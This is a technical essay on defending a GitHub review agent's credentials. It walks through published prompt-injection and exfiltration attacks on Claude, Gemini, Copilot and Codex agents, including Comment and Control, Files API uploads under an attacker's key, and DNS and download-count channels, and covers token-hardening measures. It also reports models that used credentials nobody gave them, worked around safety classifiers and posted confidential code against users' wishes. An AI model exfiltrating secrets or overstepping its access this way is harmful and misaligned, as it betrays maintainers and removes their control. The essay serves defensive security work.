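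TaintAWI misses some flaws. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that four other scanners had raised but TaintAWI had not, and found that 13 were real. Maintainers sent 26 responses to the reported flaws, and in 24 cases they accepted the report or fixed the flaw.

The tool first found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach an agent or script, then found that 362 of them had working access controls. In 335 of those, the control was part of the ready-made AI component, while 56 had an effective check written into the workflow itself, and some had both. Safe defaults in the components therefore protect far more projects than advice to maintainers does.

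Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions. Wang and colleagues don't count such a line as a defence, because the model reads the line alongside the attack. They recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text through a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads them. Checking the model's answer against a fixed list of permitted values is more dependable, although it suits labels better than prose. The review agent's posting step can't restrict the review to a list, but it can treat the review purely as text and take the pull request's number from GitHub instead of from the model.

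### Hostile input that bypasses the model

An attacker could exploit a flaw in OpenAI's Codex to steal GitHub tokens without having to persuade a model to leak them. The security company BeyondTrust published the flaw on March 30, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). Codex runs each task in a container, where it downloads the repository and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. While setting up the container, it put the Git branch name into a shell command without checking it. An attacker could put further commands in a branch name, and the shell would run them. BeyondTrust's researchers used this to read the token and expose it through the task's output or a network request.

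*The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker needed write access to the repository. Anyone with that access could target colleagues who used Codex on the same project. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) adds that the attacker could hide the commands in the branch name by using special characters that look like ordinary spaces.

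The token's short life gave only limited protection. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack so a thief could use the token before it expired. BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed all the reported issues. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI improved its input checks and how it passes text to the shell, and reduced the token's permissions, lifetime and exposure inside the container.

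The review agent could have the same weakness, and exploiting it would require less access. A stranger chooses the branch names in their own fork, and GitHub passes the name to the workflow with the pull request. If a workflow step puts that name into a shell command, the stranger can exploit it without write access to the project. Branch names or commit details were a source of the outsider's text in 18 of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed.

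Configuration files can also contain settings that the harness carries out without any decision by the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a pull request and started Claude Code. A settings file in the repository named a command to run at startup, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project. *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) reported a related flaw in Codex's command-line tool, where a project's configuration could also lead to command injection.

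A trust question doesn't help on a runner, where nobody is present to answer it. The maintainer has to configure the harness in advance to ignore settings from the fork, or keep the fork's files out of the folder where the harness looks for settings.

### A deceived user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could steal credentials by getting an employee to run a malicious prompt. The researcher emailed a colleague the prompt with a friendly request to run it in Claude Code. Most of it looked like routine setup work, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's saved Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.

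Anthropic's defences inside the model check for actions that the user didn't ask for, so they can miss an attack in which an outsider tricks the user into giving the instruction. That happened in this exercise, where the user typed the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. The result comes from a single prompt and isn't a general failure rate, but it is far above the 0.1% that Anthropic gives for single attempts at prompt injection.

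Permission requests show the user what the agent is about to do, but they may not prevent a leak. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of them. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew. A user who believes the task is legitimate also has a reason to approve every step of it.

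Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the leak. An egress filter would have blocked the outside address whatever the user intended, and a restriction on which files Claude Code could open would have kept it from reading the AWS login.

After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The prompt could now reach an agent without anyone deceiving an employee. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

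The review agent's maintainer wrote its prompt and decides which configuration files to merge, though nobody types instructions to the agent during a job. An attacker who persuades the maintainer to accept a helpful-looking addition to the instruction file would influence every later review. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a filter on authors does not block instructions in a file already part of the project. The maintainer should therefore review changes to that file as carefully as changes to the workflow.

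### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

An agent can also misuse a token when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes two cases from internal use. In one, as Papirus recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, someone asked the model to open a pull request, but the model wasn't logged in to GitHub. Instead of asking for a login, it searched the system, found someone else's personal access token and used it. In the other, the model had no tool for consulting an internal knowledge base, so it messaged a Slack bot with a Slack token it took from the machine. The American Bazaar also reports that the model sent emails without approval during testing.

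In both cases, the model was trying to do what its user had asked. GitHub and Slack accepted the tokens because they were valid. The restrictions on file access failed, letting the agent read credentials it should not have used.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this more capable model inspected the memory of running processes to obtain credentials for a messaging service, source control and Anthropic's API. In another case, it posted confidential code publicly on GitHub against its user's wishes. An egress filter that allows GitHub, as the review agent's does, would not have prevented that.

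Sophos describes another incident, from an evaluation in which Anthropic had assigned Claude a hacking exercise. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the real public registry of Python packages, where it stayed for about an hour and reached 15 systems. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to examine them. Claude's code took credentials from the scanner and used them to move through the company's network. Anthropic had authorised an attack, but not on that company. This is weaker evidence about an ordinary coding agent than the Opus 4.6 cases, because the exercise called for hostile behaviour, but it does show that a model can misjudge which systems its task covers.

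Such behaviour appears to be rare. Anthropic reports that monitoring internal use of a later model, Mythos 5.1, revealed cases where it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these and similar cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (individual model replies), a figure that isn't specific to credentials. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job, so the share of jobs affected could be higher.

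The review agent could face an obstacle like the one Opus 4.6 met if GitHub rejects its review because the GITHUB_TOKEN lacks a permission. The agent should report the error and stop, but it might look for another token that works. Narrow permissions protect well against theft but make such rejections more likely. A maintainer who restricts the agent's own token should therefore make sure that the sandbox doesn't contain a more powerful one, such as a personal access token left by an earlier step in the job.

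## How a token leaves through permitted connections

An attacker who has hijacked the review agent still has to get its tokens out of the sandbox, and the egress filter allows connections only to GitHub and the model provider. Researchers have taken secrets out through both kinds of service while the filter worked as configured. The filter checks which service the agent contacts but not whose account it uses, so an attacker can receive the tokens through their own account on the same service.

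### What an egress filter can read

The simplest filters check the destination's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network, against a list. An address is weak evidence of who is at the other end, because large hosting networks serve many unrelated sites from the same address.

Agent sandboxes more often filter by domain name. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts nearly all of the agent's web traffic, so the filter cannot read the requests. It can usually read the domain, because the program sends it before encryption begins. In Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a proxy outside the sandbox allows or blocks each connection based on the domain name the program gives, without decrypting the traffic.

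Code inside the sandbox can disguise its destination through domain fronting, in which it gives the filter the name of a permitted site but puts a different site's name inside the encrypted request. If one hosting network serves both sites, it may deliver the request to the second. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code could use such methods to reach hosts outside the permitted list, and that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can also let code exfiltrate data.

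A proxy that performs TLS interception can read the whole request. The maintainer installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real service. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again for GitHub or the model provider. Anthropic recommends such a custom proxy to users who need stronger guarantees. But the proxy handles every secret in the traffic unencrypted, so a flaw in it can expose them all.

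The table shows what each kind of filter has to go on if the agent tries to write to an attacker's repository on GitHub.

| Filter checks | What it can read | Can it recognise the attacker's repository? |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The address of GitHub's servers | No |
| Domain name | GitHub's domain | No |
| Full request | Domain, path, headers (including any token) and body | Yes, if the maintainer writes a rule for it |

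A list of allowed domains stops simpler thefts, such as the upload to an unknown address in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but it has to cover every tool. Claude Code's network sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, and its web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules.

### One domain, many owners

GitHub serves the maintainer's repository and the attacker's from the same domain. Similarly, a model provider typically receives every customer's calls at one address and identifies the account by its API key. An allowlist that permits the domain therefore lets the agent reach the attacker's account as well as the legitimate one. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because the agent can use every function the domain offers.

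A tool that only reads can still leak data. Claude Code's web-fetching tool treated all of huggingface.co as approved when it should have approved only particular paths, so it could fetch files from an attacker's repository there without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts such fetches as downloads, which gave an attacker a covert channel. An agent under the attacker's control could send information through its choice of files, and the attacker could read it from the download counts. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

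The review agent could leak a stolen token through GitHub in two ways. It could write the token to a repository that the attacker controls, but the GITHUB_TOKEN has no permission there, so the attacker would have to supply another access token in the injected text. It could also use its existing permission to write the stolen token to the maintainer's public repository, where the attacker could read it. The second way is simpler, and three vendors' agents have proved vulnerable to it or to a close variant.

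### Comment and Control

On April 15, 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The title of Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) plays on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hacked machines and collects data from them. Here GitHub was the channel in both directions, so the attacker needed no server. The attacker wrote an instruction in a pull request or issue, the agent read it, and the stolen tokens came back as a comment or a commit. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan test the agents from Google and GitHub.

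Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, is the closest of the three to the review agent. Its workflow pasted each pull request's title into the prompt, placed no restrictions on Claude's tools, and passed Claude every environment variable. A malicious title led Claude to list the running processes and their environment variables, and Claude reported the output as a security finding. The workflow then posted that finding, which contained the model API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN, as a comment on the pull request.

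Google's Gemini CLI Action put issue titles, descriptions and comments into its agent's prompt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, an attacker added a fake trusted-content section, which overrode Gemini's safety instructions. Gemini then published its own model API key in a comment on the issue.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended. It starts work on an issue only when a user assigns the issue to it, so Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment. The user saw a harmless request and assigned it. GitHub had also placed three protections around the model, and Guan got past each of them:

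- A filter removed secrets from the shell's environment. The harness's process and an MCP server still had them, and the shell could read the environments of both.
- A scanner checked each commit for text in the format of a known token. Copilot encoded the data first, so the scanner found no match.
- A firewall limited connections to a list of domains. GitHub was on the list, because the agent has to push its work there.

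Copilot committed a 158 KB file of encoded process data and opened a pull request with it. Guan downloaded the file, decoded it and found four credentials from the MCP server's process.

| Agent | Secrets exposed | Bounty | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Model API key, GITHUB_TOKEN | $100 | Blocked the program that lists processes; added security advice to the documentation |
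| Gemini CLI Action | Model API key | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot agent | GITHUB_TOKEN, Copilot API token, personal access token, a one-time value for the job | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which is critical. Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built the environment filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub then called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid the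 bounty in March 2026.

None of these changes closes the route. Blocking one program leaves other ways to read the same environments, including the files under /proc that the file-reading tool opened in Microsoft's test. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix but still considers the agent's access to tools too broad. Google's new instructions leave its agent with the same tools. The Next Web reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability scanner would therefore not warn a project that keeps an old version of one of these agents.

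These demonstrations by researchers show that the thefts were possible but reveal little about how often an attempt would succeed. Isbarov and colleagues later found that most of the models they tested resisted instructions in the text of a pull request, and the wording that worked for Guan may fail against those models. But any instruction that a model follows, whatever its wording, can make the agent send the tokens out in the same way. Such an instruction could come from a configuration file, for example.

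The failure occurred at the boundary between the agent's tools and the processes that held the tokens. Guan recommends listing the tools, secrets and network access each agent is allowed, because a list of forbidden items always leaves something out.

### Uploading to the model provider under an attacker's key

A maintainer may notice a token posted in a public comment. An attacker can avoid this by sending the token to their own account with the model provider.

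Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed this in October 2025 with the code-running sandbox in Claude's chat service. The sandbox's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first domain on its list of allowed domains was api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's own API. Willison found github.com on the list too.

The API includes a Files API, which lets customers upload files for Claude to use. It stores each file in the account whose key comes with the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a theft in four steps:

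1. The user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. Claude follows them and saves the user's most recent conversation as a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude uploads the file with an API key that the attacker included in the document.
4. The file appears in the attacker's account, where the attacker can open it.

An attacker could take any number of files this way, each up to 30 MB. Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused for some time, especially when an API key was in plain view. The attack worked reliably after Rehberger mixed harmless code in with the upload.

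Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying the flaw was a model safety issue. On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws are in scope and blamed the closure on a process error.

This route still worked in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, two days after the agent's release. A document disguised as a skill contained instructions in tiny white text, and Claude uploaded a confidential loan estimate from the user's folder to the attacker's account without needing approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route.

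A stranger could try this on the review agent by putting their own model API key in a pull request. If the provider offers file storage, the agent could upload both of its tokens under that key. The egress filter would record an ordinary connection to the provider, and only the pull request would appear on GitHub. The attacker takes a risk, because the provider could investigate the account the key belongs to.

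### Rejecting credentials the proxy does not recognise

Rehberger proposed allowing the sandbox to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic has since built this for Cowork. Its May 2026 post describes a proxy that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes them on only if they carry the session token that Anthropic issued to the virtual machine sending the request. The proxy rejects requests with any other credential, such as a key from a malicious document.

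Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request made with an attacker's key from any other customer's request. The post describes the fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the chat service's sandbox, where Rehberger found the flaw, has the same protection.

The Cowork proxy also blocks request headers that would let Anthropic's servers fetch a web address for the agent. The address could contain a secret, and the sandbox's filter could not block the connection because it would start from Anthropic's servers. Checking credentials would not catch this, because the request could carry the correct token.

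The review agent's maintainer could apply the same rule to both services by having the proxy accept only the maintainer's key on calls to the model provider and only the job's GITHUB_TOKEN on calls to GitHub. That would close the model-provider route as Rehberger used it and stop the agent from writing to an attacker's repository with an attacker's token. A proxy can also add the real tokens itself, so the agent never holds them.

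For the rule to work, the proxy has to check every place where a service accepts credentials. The maintainer should also block SSH, an encrypted protocol that Git can use and that a web proxy does not read. Requests with no credential need a separate rule, because anyone can read a public repository and the Hugging Face flaw shows that reading can leak data. Limiting those requests to the project's own repository would solve most of the problem.

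The proxy is safer outside the sandbox, with the sandbox's only network connection running through it. On a GitHub runner, the job's user can take administrator rights, so a stranger's code could switch off a proxy on the same machine.

Checking credentials does not stop the theft in Comment and Control, because the review agent posts to the right repository with its own GITHUB_TOKEN, which the proxy recognises. To stop the theft at the proxy, the maintainer would need a rule about the content of the review, but an agent can encode a token in more ways than a rule can cover.

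### Images, logs and DNS lookups

Some data leaves through a program outside the sandbox, where the egress filter has no effect. In the OpenHands case, the user's browser sent out the GitHub token when it loaded an image in the chat window, without a click. The blog Embrace The Red suggests a Content-Security-Policy, with which a website tells the browser which domains it may load images from. Some vendors instead show the user the full address and ask for confirmation. The blog published the flaw on August 9, 2025, 148 days after reporting it, and the developers had not yet released a fix.

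Tokens can leave through public logs too. In Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the stolen tokens also appeared in the job's log. An attacker who collects them there can avoid leaving them in the pull request's conversation, and few maintainers read the logs of a job that succeeded. Maintainers can prevent this by keeping the agent's output and tool results out of the log instead of relying on GitHub's masking.

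A DNS lookup can leak a secret even if the filter then blocks the connection. Before a program connects to a domain, it normally queries a DNS server for the matching IP address. If that server does not have the address stored, it forwards the query to the server responsible for the domain. If the attacker controls that server, the agent can leak a secret by putting it in the first part of the name it looks up. The maintainer can prevent this by giving the sandbox no DNS service and having the proxy look up addresses for permitted domains only.

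### How small a token is

A maintainer might try to limit how much data the agent can send. This works poorly for tokens because they are so short.

GitHub explained the format it introduced in 2021 in *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*. A token has 40 characters. The first four, such as "ghs_", give its type, and the last six are a checksum that helps scanners to recognise a real token. The other 30 are random, and each is one of 62 symbols: the capital letters, the small letters and the digits. The information in them is

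30 × log₂ 62 ≈ 30 × 5.954 ≈ 178.6 bits,

or about 22 bytes. GitHub rounds the number of bits down to 178. A thief needs only those 30 characters, because the prefix is public and anyone who knows the method can calculate the checksum.

On April 27, 2026, GitHub began to change the format of the GITHUB_TOKEN, which it issues to Actions jobs, and of the tokens it issues to GitHub Apps, which are integrations with their own permissions. *Notice about upcoming new format for GitHub App installation tokens* (GitHub, 2026) gives the new length as about 520 characters. The new token contains signed details about the app and the installation it is for. It also has two dots after the prefix, where the old format has none, according to *GitHub App installation tokens* (GitHub, 2026). The change does not affect personal access tokens or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their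 own machines.

The 179-bit figure therefore no longer applies to the review agent's GITHUB_TOKEN, but the conclusion still holds. Even if all 520 characters were unpredictable, the token would contain only about 3,100 bits, or less than 400 bytes. A single GitHub comment, which is limited to 65,536 characters, can hold 126 tokens in the new format or 1,638 in the old one.

The agent could also leak a token through a much narrower channel. If it could send only one yes-or-no signal per request, for instance by fetching one of two files, it could send an old token in 179 requests and a new one in about 3,100. A request limit low enough to prevent this would probably also prevent the agent from working.

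The new format can also break a maintainer's own filters. GitHub warned developers that new tokens may not match patterns that expect exactly 36 letters and digits after the prefix. A filter that uses such a pattern to remove tokens from the agent's output may let a new GITHUB_TOKEN through even when the agent hasn't encoded it.

Limits on volume are more useful against the theft of whole files, such as the 30 MB uploads that the Files API allowed. In Guan's test, Copilot pushed a file containing the environment of every process on the machine. A limit of 10 KB per commit would have stopped that file, but the four credentials alone would have fitted within the limit.

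## What a stolen token allows, and how to issue weaker ones

An egress filter cannot reliably stop something as small as a token from leaving through GitHub or the model provider. The damage from a theft depends on what the token permits and how long it works, and the maintainer decides much of this when setting up the agent. The review agent's GITHUB_TOKEN covers one repository and expires when the job ends. The agent's model API key may never expire, and a thief could run up a large bill with it in a day.

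### What each GitHub token can reach

A personal access token lets a program act as the person who created it. The classic kind has broad permissions, called scopes, that apply to every repository the person can use. A fine-grained token works only with repositories that belong to one user or organisation. Its creator can limit it to a few of them and choose a separate permission for each kind of action.

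Automation can instead use a GitHub App, which an administrator installs on selected repositories. The App signs a request with its private key, and GitHub returns an installation token. This token can be limited to fewer repositories and permissions than the administrator granted. The GITHUB_TOKEN is an installation token that GitHub Actions obtains for each job.

The lifetimes and revocation rights below come from GitHub's reference on credential types.

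| Token | Reach | Lifetime | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Every repository its owner can use, within its scopes | Long-lived | Its owner |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation | Up to a year, or no expiry | Its owner, or the organisation's owners |
| GitHub App installation token | Repositories where the App is installed, or fewer | One hour | The App's owner, or the organisation's owners by uninstalling the App |
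| GITHUB_TOKEN | The workflow's own repository | Until the job ends | Nobody, by hand |

Organisation owners cannot see or revoke individual classic tokens, although they can bar all of them from the organisation. They can revoke a fine-grained token's access, but any SSH keys that a thief created with it keep working. GitHub revokes a personal access token that nobody has used for a year, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. A thief who keeps using a token with no expiry date therefore prevents this revocation.

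A thief with the review agent's GITHUB_TOKEN could post reviews as the project's bot, edit descriptions and close pull requests. The thief could not push code or merge, because the token lacks write access to the repository's contents. The maintainer cannot revoke the token directly, but cancelling the job should invalidate it.

A stolen personal access token with write access is much more dangerous, because a thief can use it to obtain a project's other secrets. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026) describes the Gheist campaign, in which attackers used tokens from more than 850 accounts. Their program pushed a branch with a new workflow to each repository a token could reach, and the push started the workflow. The workflow printed the repository's secrets to its log in an encoding that bypassed GitHub's masking. The program then downloaded the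 log and deleted the run.

The security company Wiz checked public runs and found that GitHub had held all of them for a collaborator's approval, so none leaked anything. The hold doesn't apply to private repositories, and some runs there finished. Even with write access to the code, a GITHUB_TOKEN would be poorly suited to this attack, because it can't change workflow files and a push made with it doesn't start another workflow.

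### What a model API key is worth

A stolen model API key can quickly run up a large bill. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key being stolen. Another developer reported a bill of $1 million, and a small business reported one of $10,000. These are victims' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how large a bill can get than of the typical loss.

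A thief can also sell the access. The security company Symantec compares stolen AI keys to payment card data, because a criminal can turn either directly into money (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*). Running up usage on a victim's account is sometimes called LLMjacking. The thief's requests appear to come from the victim, which can help the thief get past safeguards that trust a known developer.

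A key may also give access to stored data. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, 2026) found that anyone with a valid Gemini key can access uploaded files and cached data. Google had for years told developers that its API keys for services such as Maps were not secret, and many developers put them in public web pages. Gemini later accepted the same keys, which shows that a key's permissions can grow after its owner has judged it harmless. Leon's team found nearly 3,000 public keys that had gained access to Gemini this way.

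Google is replacing these "standard" keys, which identify a project for billing but not the caller. Each new authorization key acts as a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person, and by default works only with the Gemini API. Google has refused unrestricted standard keys since June 19. It plans to reject all standard keys in September, according to a June 2026 copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

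All three providers let a customer set up units with separate access, which Anthropic calls workspaces and OpenAI and Google call projects. Stored files belong to a unit, and any key with sufficient permissions in that unit can normally use them. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* recommends creating each key in a project that serves no other purpose. If the review agent's key had its own unit at any of the three providers, a thief who took the key would be able to read only the files stored for that agent.

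An Anthropic key can cover a single workspace or every workspace its owner can use. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends a service account for automated jobs, since a personal key acts as one employee and stops working when that person leaves. When creating a key, the customer chooses a preset lifetime from three hours to 30 days, a custom period, or no expiry. OpenAI's project keys can exclude certain kinds of request, so the maintainer could deny the review agent's key access to stored files.

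Anthropic can also restrict a key to certain IP addresses. This works well for a company's own servers but poorly for GitHub's standard runners, whose addresses come from a large, changing pool shared by many customers. A thief could get an address from the same pool by starting a job on GitHub.

Spending limits reduce the loss from a stolen token. Google lets project owners set a monthly cap and also applies a maximum to the whole billing account, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. Anthropic offers limits for individual workspaces. OpenAI's project budgets have traditionally sent alerts without stopping requests, so a maintainer should check what happens when the budget runs out. Even with a cap that blocks further requests, a thief can use up the month's budget and stop the review agent from working.

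### How long a thief can use a token

A token stops working when it expires or when someone revokes it, whichever happens earlier. The thief's window of use is therefore

window = min(expiry, revocation) − first use,

or zero if the token has already stopped working. Suppose that a thief steals a token as soon as the service issues it, and that the owner notices after six hours and revokes it at once. The table compares a one-hour token with a 90-day token, which lasts 2,160 hours.

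| Case | One-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| The thief uses it immediately | min(1, 6) − 0 = 1 hour | min(2,160, 6) − 0 = 6 hours |
| The thief first uses it after two hours | 0 | min(2,160, 6) − 2 = 4 hours |
| The thief uses it immediately and nobody notices | 1 hour | 2,160 hours |

If the owner notices the theft within six hours, the shorter lifetime cuts the window from six hours to one. It helps most when nobody notices the theft, because it then cuts the window by almost 90 days.

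A short lifetime also helps against thieves who collect tokens first and use them later. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved logins from infected computers, and their operators often sell the stolen data. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) warns that this data includes AI session tokens and API keys that still work. A service issues a session token after the user has logged in, so a thief who presents it may not need the password or a second login step. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that in data Wiz analysed, GitHub App, OAuth and personal access tokens made up roughly 10% of stolen secrets, and credentials for AI platforms made up about 5%.

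An hour is still enough time for an automated attack. BeyondTrust's researchers could use Codex's short-lived GitHub token before it expired, and the Gheist program deleted its workflow runs within seconds of collecting the secrets.

An attacker who controls the agent can also extend the GITHUB_TOKEN's lifetime by making the job last longer. A review that normally takes ten minutes could keep running until GitHub's six-hour limit, and the token would keep working until then. The maintainer can prevent this by setting a much shorter time limit for the job.

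### Narrower permissions and Anthropic's objection

The easiest way to weaken a token is to remove permissions that the agent doesn't need. For the GITHUB_TOKEN, the maintainer lists the required permissions in the workflow, and GitHub withholds nearly everything else.

Anthropic has argued against relying on narrow token permissions. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service, in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker with the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic calls narrow permissions an obvious mitigation, but one that "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Because Claude keeps getting more capable, Anthropic instead made the tokens inaccessible from the sandbox.

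A more capable model cannot exceed a token's permissions, because GitHub's servers enforce them and will refuse a push from a token without write access. But the maintainer may underestimate what an attacker could do with the permissions that remain. For example, an attacker with permission to write to pull requests could post a persuasive false review that leads someone to merge dangerous code. With a personal access token, a comment or label might also start another workflow that has more access. A more capable model may find such combinations where an earlier one did not. A narrow token can also lead a model to look for a stronger one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it had no GitHub login.

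Anthropic's argument is a good reason to add other defences to narrow permissions, but a weak reason to leave narrow permissions out. They take little effort, also limit what human thieves can do, and remain useful after a token has left the sandbox. Anthropic's redesigned service uses a separate access token for each Git repository, which limits what each token can access.

### Short-lived tokens that a job gets by proving its identity

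The maintainer stores the model API key in GitHub because the provider needs some way to recognise the job. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for passing proof of identity between services, can replace that stored key:

1. The maintainer tells the model provider to trust identity tokens signed by GitHub, and writes a rule about which jobs may have access.
2. When the job runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token that states the repository, branch and workflow.
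3. The harness sends this to the provider, which checks the signature and the rule.
4. The provider returns a short-lived access token for calling the model.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* and OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* both describe this exchange for GitHub Actions. Google Cloud also accepts GitHub's identity tokens, so a workflow can use Gemini through Google Cloud without a Gemini API key.

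An Anthropic customer can set the access token's lifetime to anything from one minute to 24 hours, and the default is one hour. The token cannot last longer than twice the time left on the identity token, with a minimum of one minute. If the identity token has five minutes left, the access token lasts at most ten minutes.

By default, this token grants the same access to the workspace as an ordinary API key, so the exchange shortens the token's lifetime without reducing its permissions. OpenAI lets the administrator attach a smaller set of permissions to each rule.

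A broad rule can undo much of the benefit. If a provider accepts any workflow in the repository, an attacker with a stolen GitHub token can push a branch with a new workflow, as in Gheist, and that workflow can request model access. Wiz recommends trusting only protected branches, which outsiders and most contributors cannot change directly. An example rule from OpenAI requires both the right repository and its main branch. The maintainer can also require the specific workflow that runs the review.

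The maintainer must also delete the old API key. Anthropic's software libraries use an API key over the identity exchange if they find both, so a forgotten key can stay in use unnoticed. OpenAI's Codex uses the identity exchange first, but a thief could still steal the unused key.

Even with federation, running the token exchange inside the sandbox is unsafe. When a job is allowed to request identity tokens, GitHub stores the request URL and a temporary credential in environment variables. If the agent's shell can read them, an attacker can obtain an identity token and exchange it for model access. Anthropic describes federation as only as strong as the identity provider behind it. On a runner, its security also depends on how well the maintainer protects those variables.

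The review agent already receives a short-lived GITHUB_TOKEN for access to GitHub itself. A program that runs elsewhere can use a GitHub App to obtain one-hour installation tokens, but the App's private key doesn't expire, and anyone who holds it can obtain new tokens indefinitely, so the maintainer should never put it in the sandbox. None of the nine credential types in GitHub's reference is issued in exchange for another provider's identity token.

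### Tokens that need a key the thief lacks

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, even if it lasts only ten minutes. To use a key-bound token, a program must also prove that it holds a particular private key.

In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the service ties the token to the public key. For each request, the program signs with the private key a short statement containing the request's web address, its method, the time and a unique identifier. The service checks the signature against the public key. A thief with only the token cannot produce a valid signature, and a statement signed for one address does not work for another.

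Mutual TLS does a similar check when the connection opens. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. A service can record the certificate in the token and reject the token on any connection that doesn't use that certificate. Transmit Security's *Authenticate using mutual TLS* describes this binding as a protection against token theft.

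The services that the review agent might use offer little of this for their tokens today:

| Service | Short-lived token for a GitHub job | Key-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes, the GITHUB_TOKEN | None in its list of credentials |
| Anthropic | Yes, through OIDC | None among its listed methods |
| OpenAI | Yes, through OIDC | No, but it can require a certificate as well as a token |
| Google | Yes, through Google Cloud | In Google Cloud, for programs that identify themselves with certificates |

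Git over SSH is a partial exception at GitHub, because the program proves that it holds a private key without sending it. SSH works for fetching and pushing code but not for posting a review. GitLab has built a DPoP check for personal access tokens (*Add DPoP checks in GraphQL and API requests*). The user signs a proof with an SSH key, and a request with the token alone fails.

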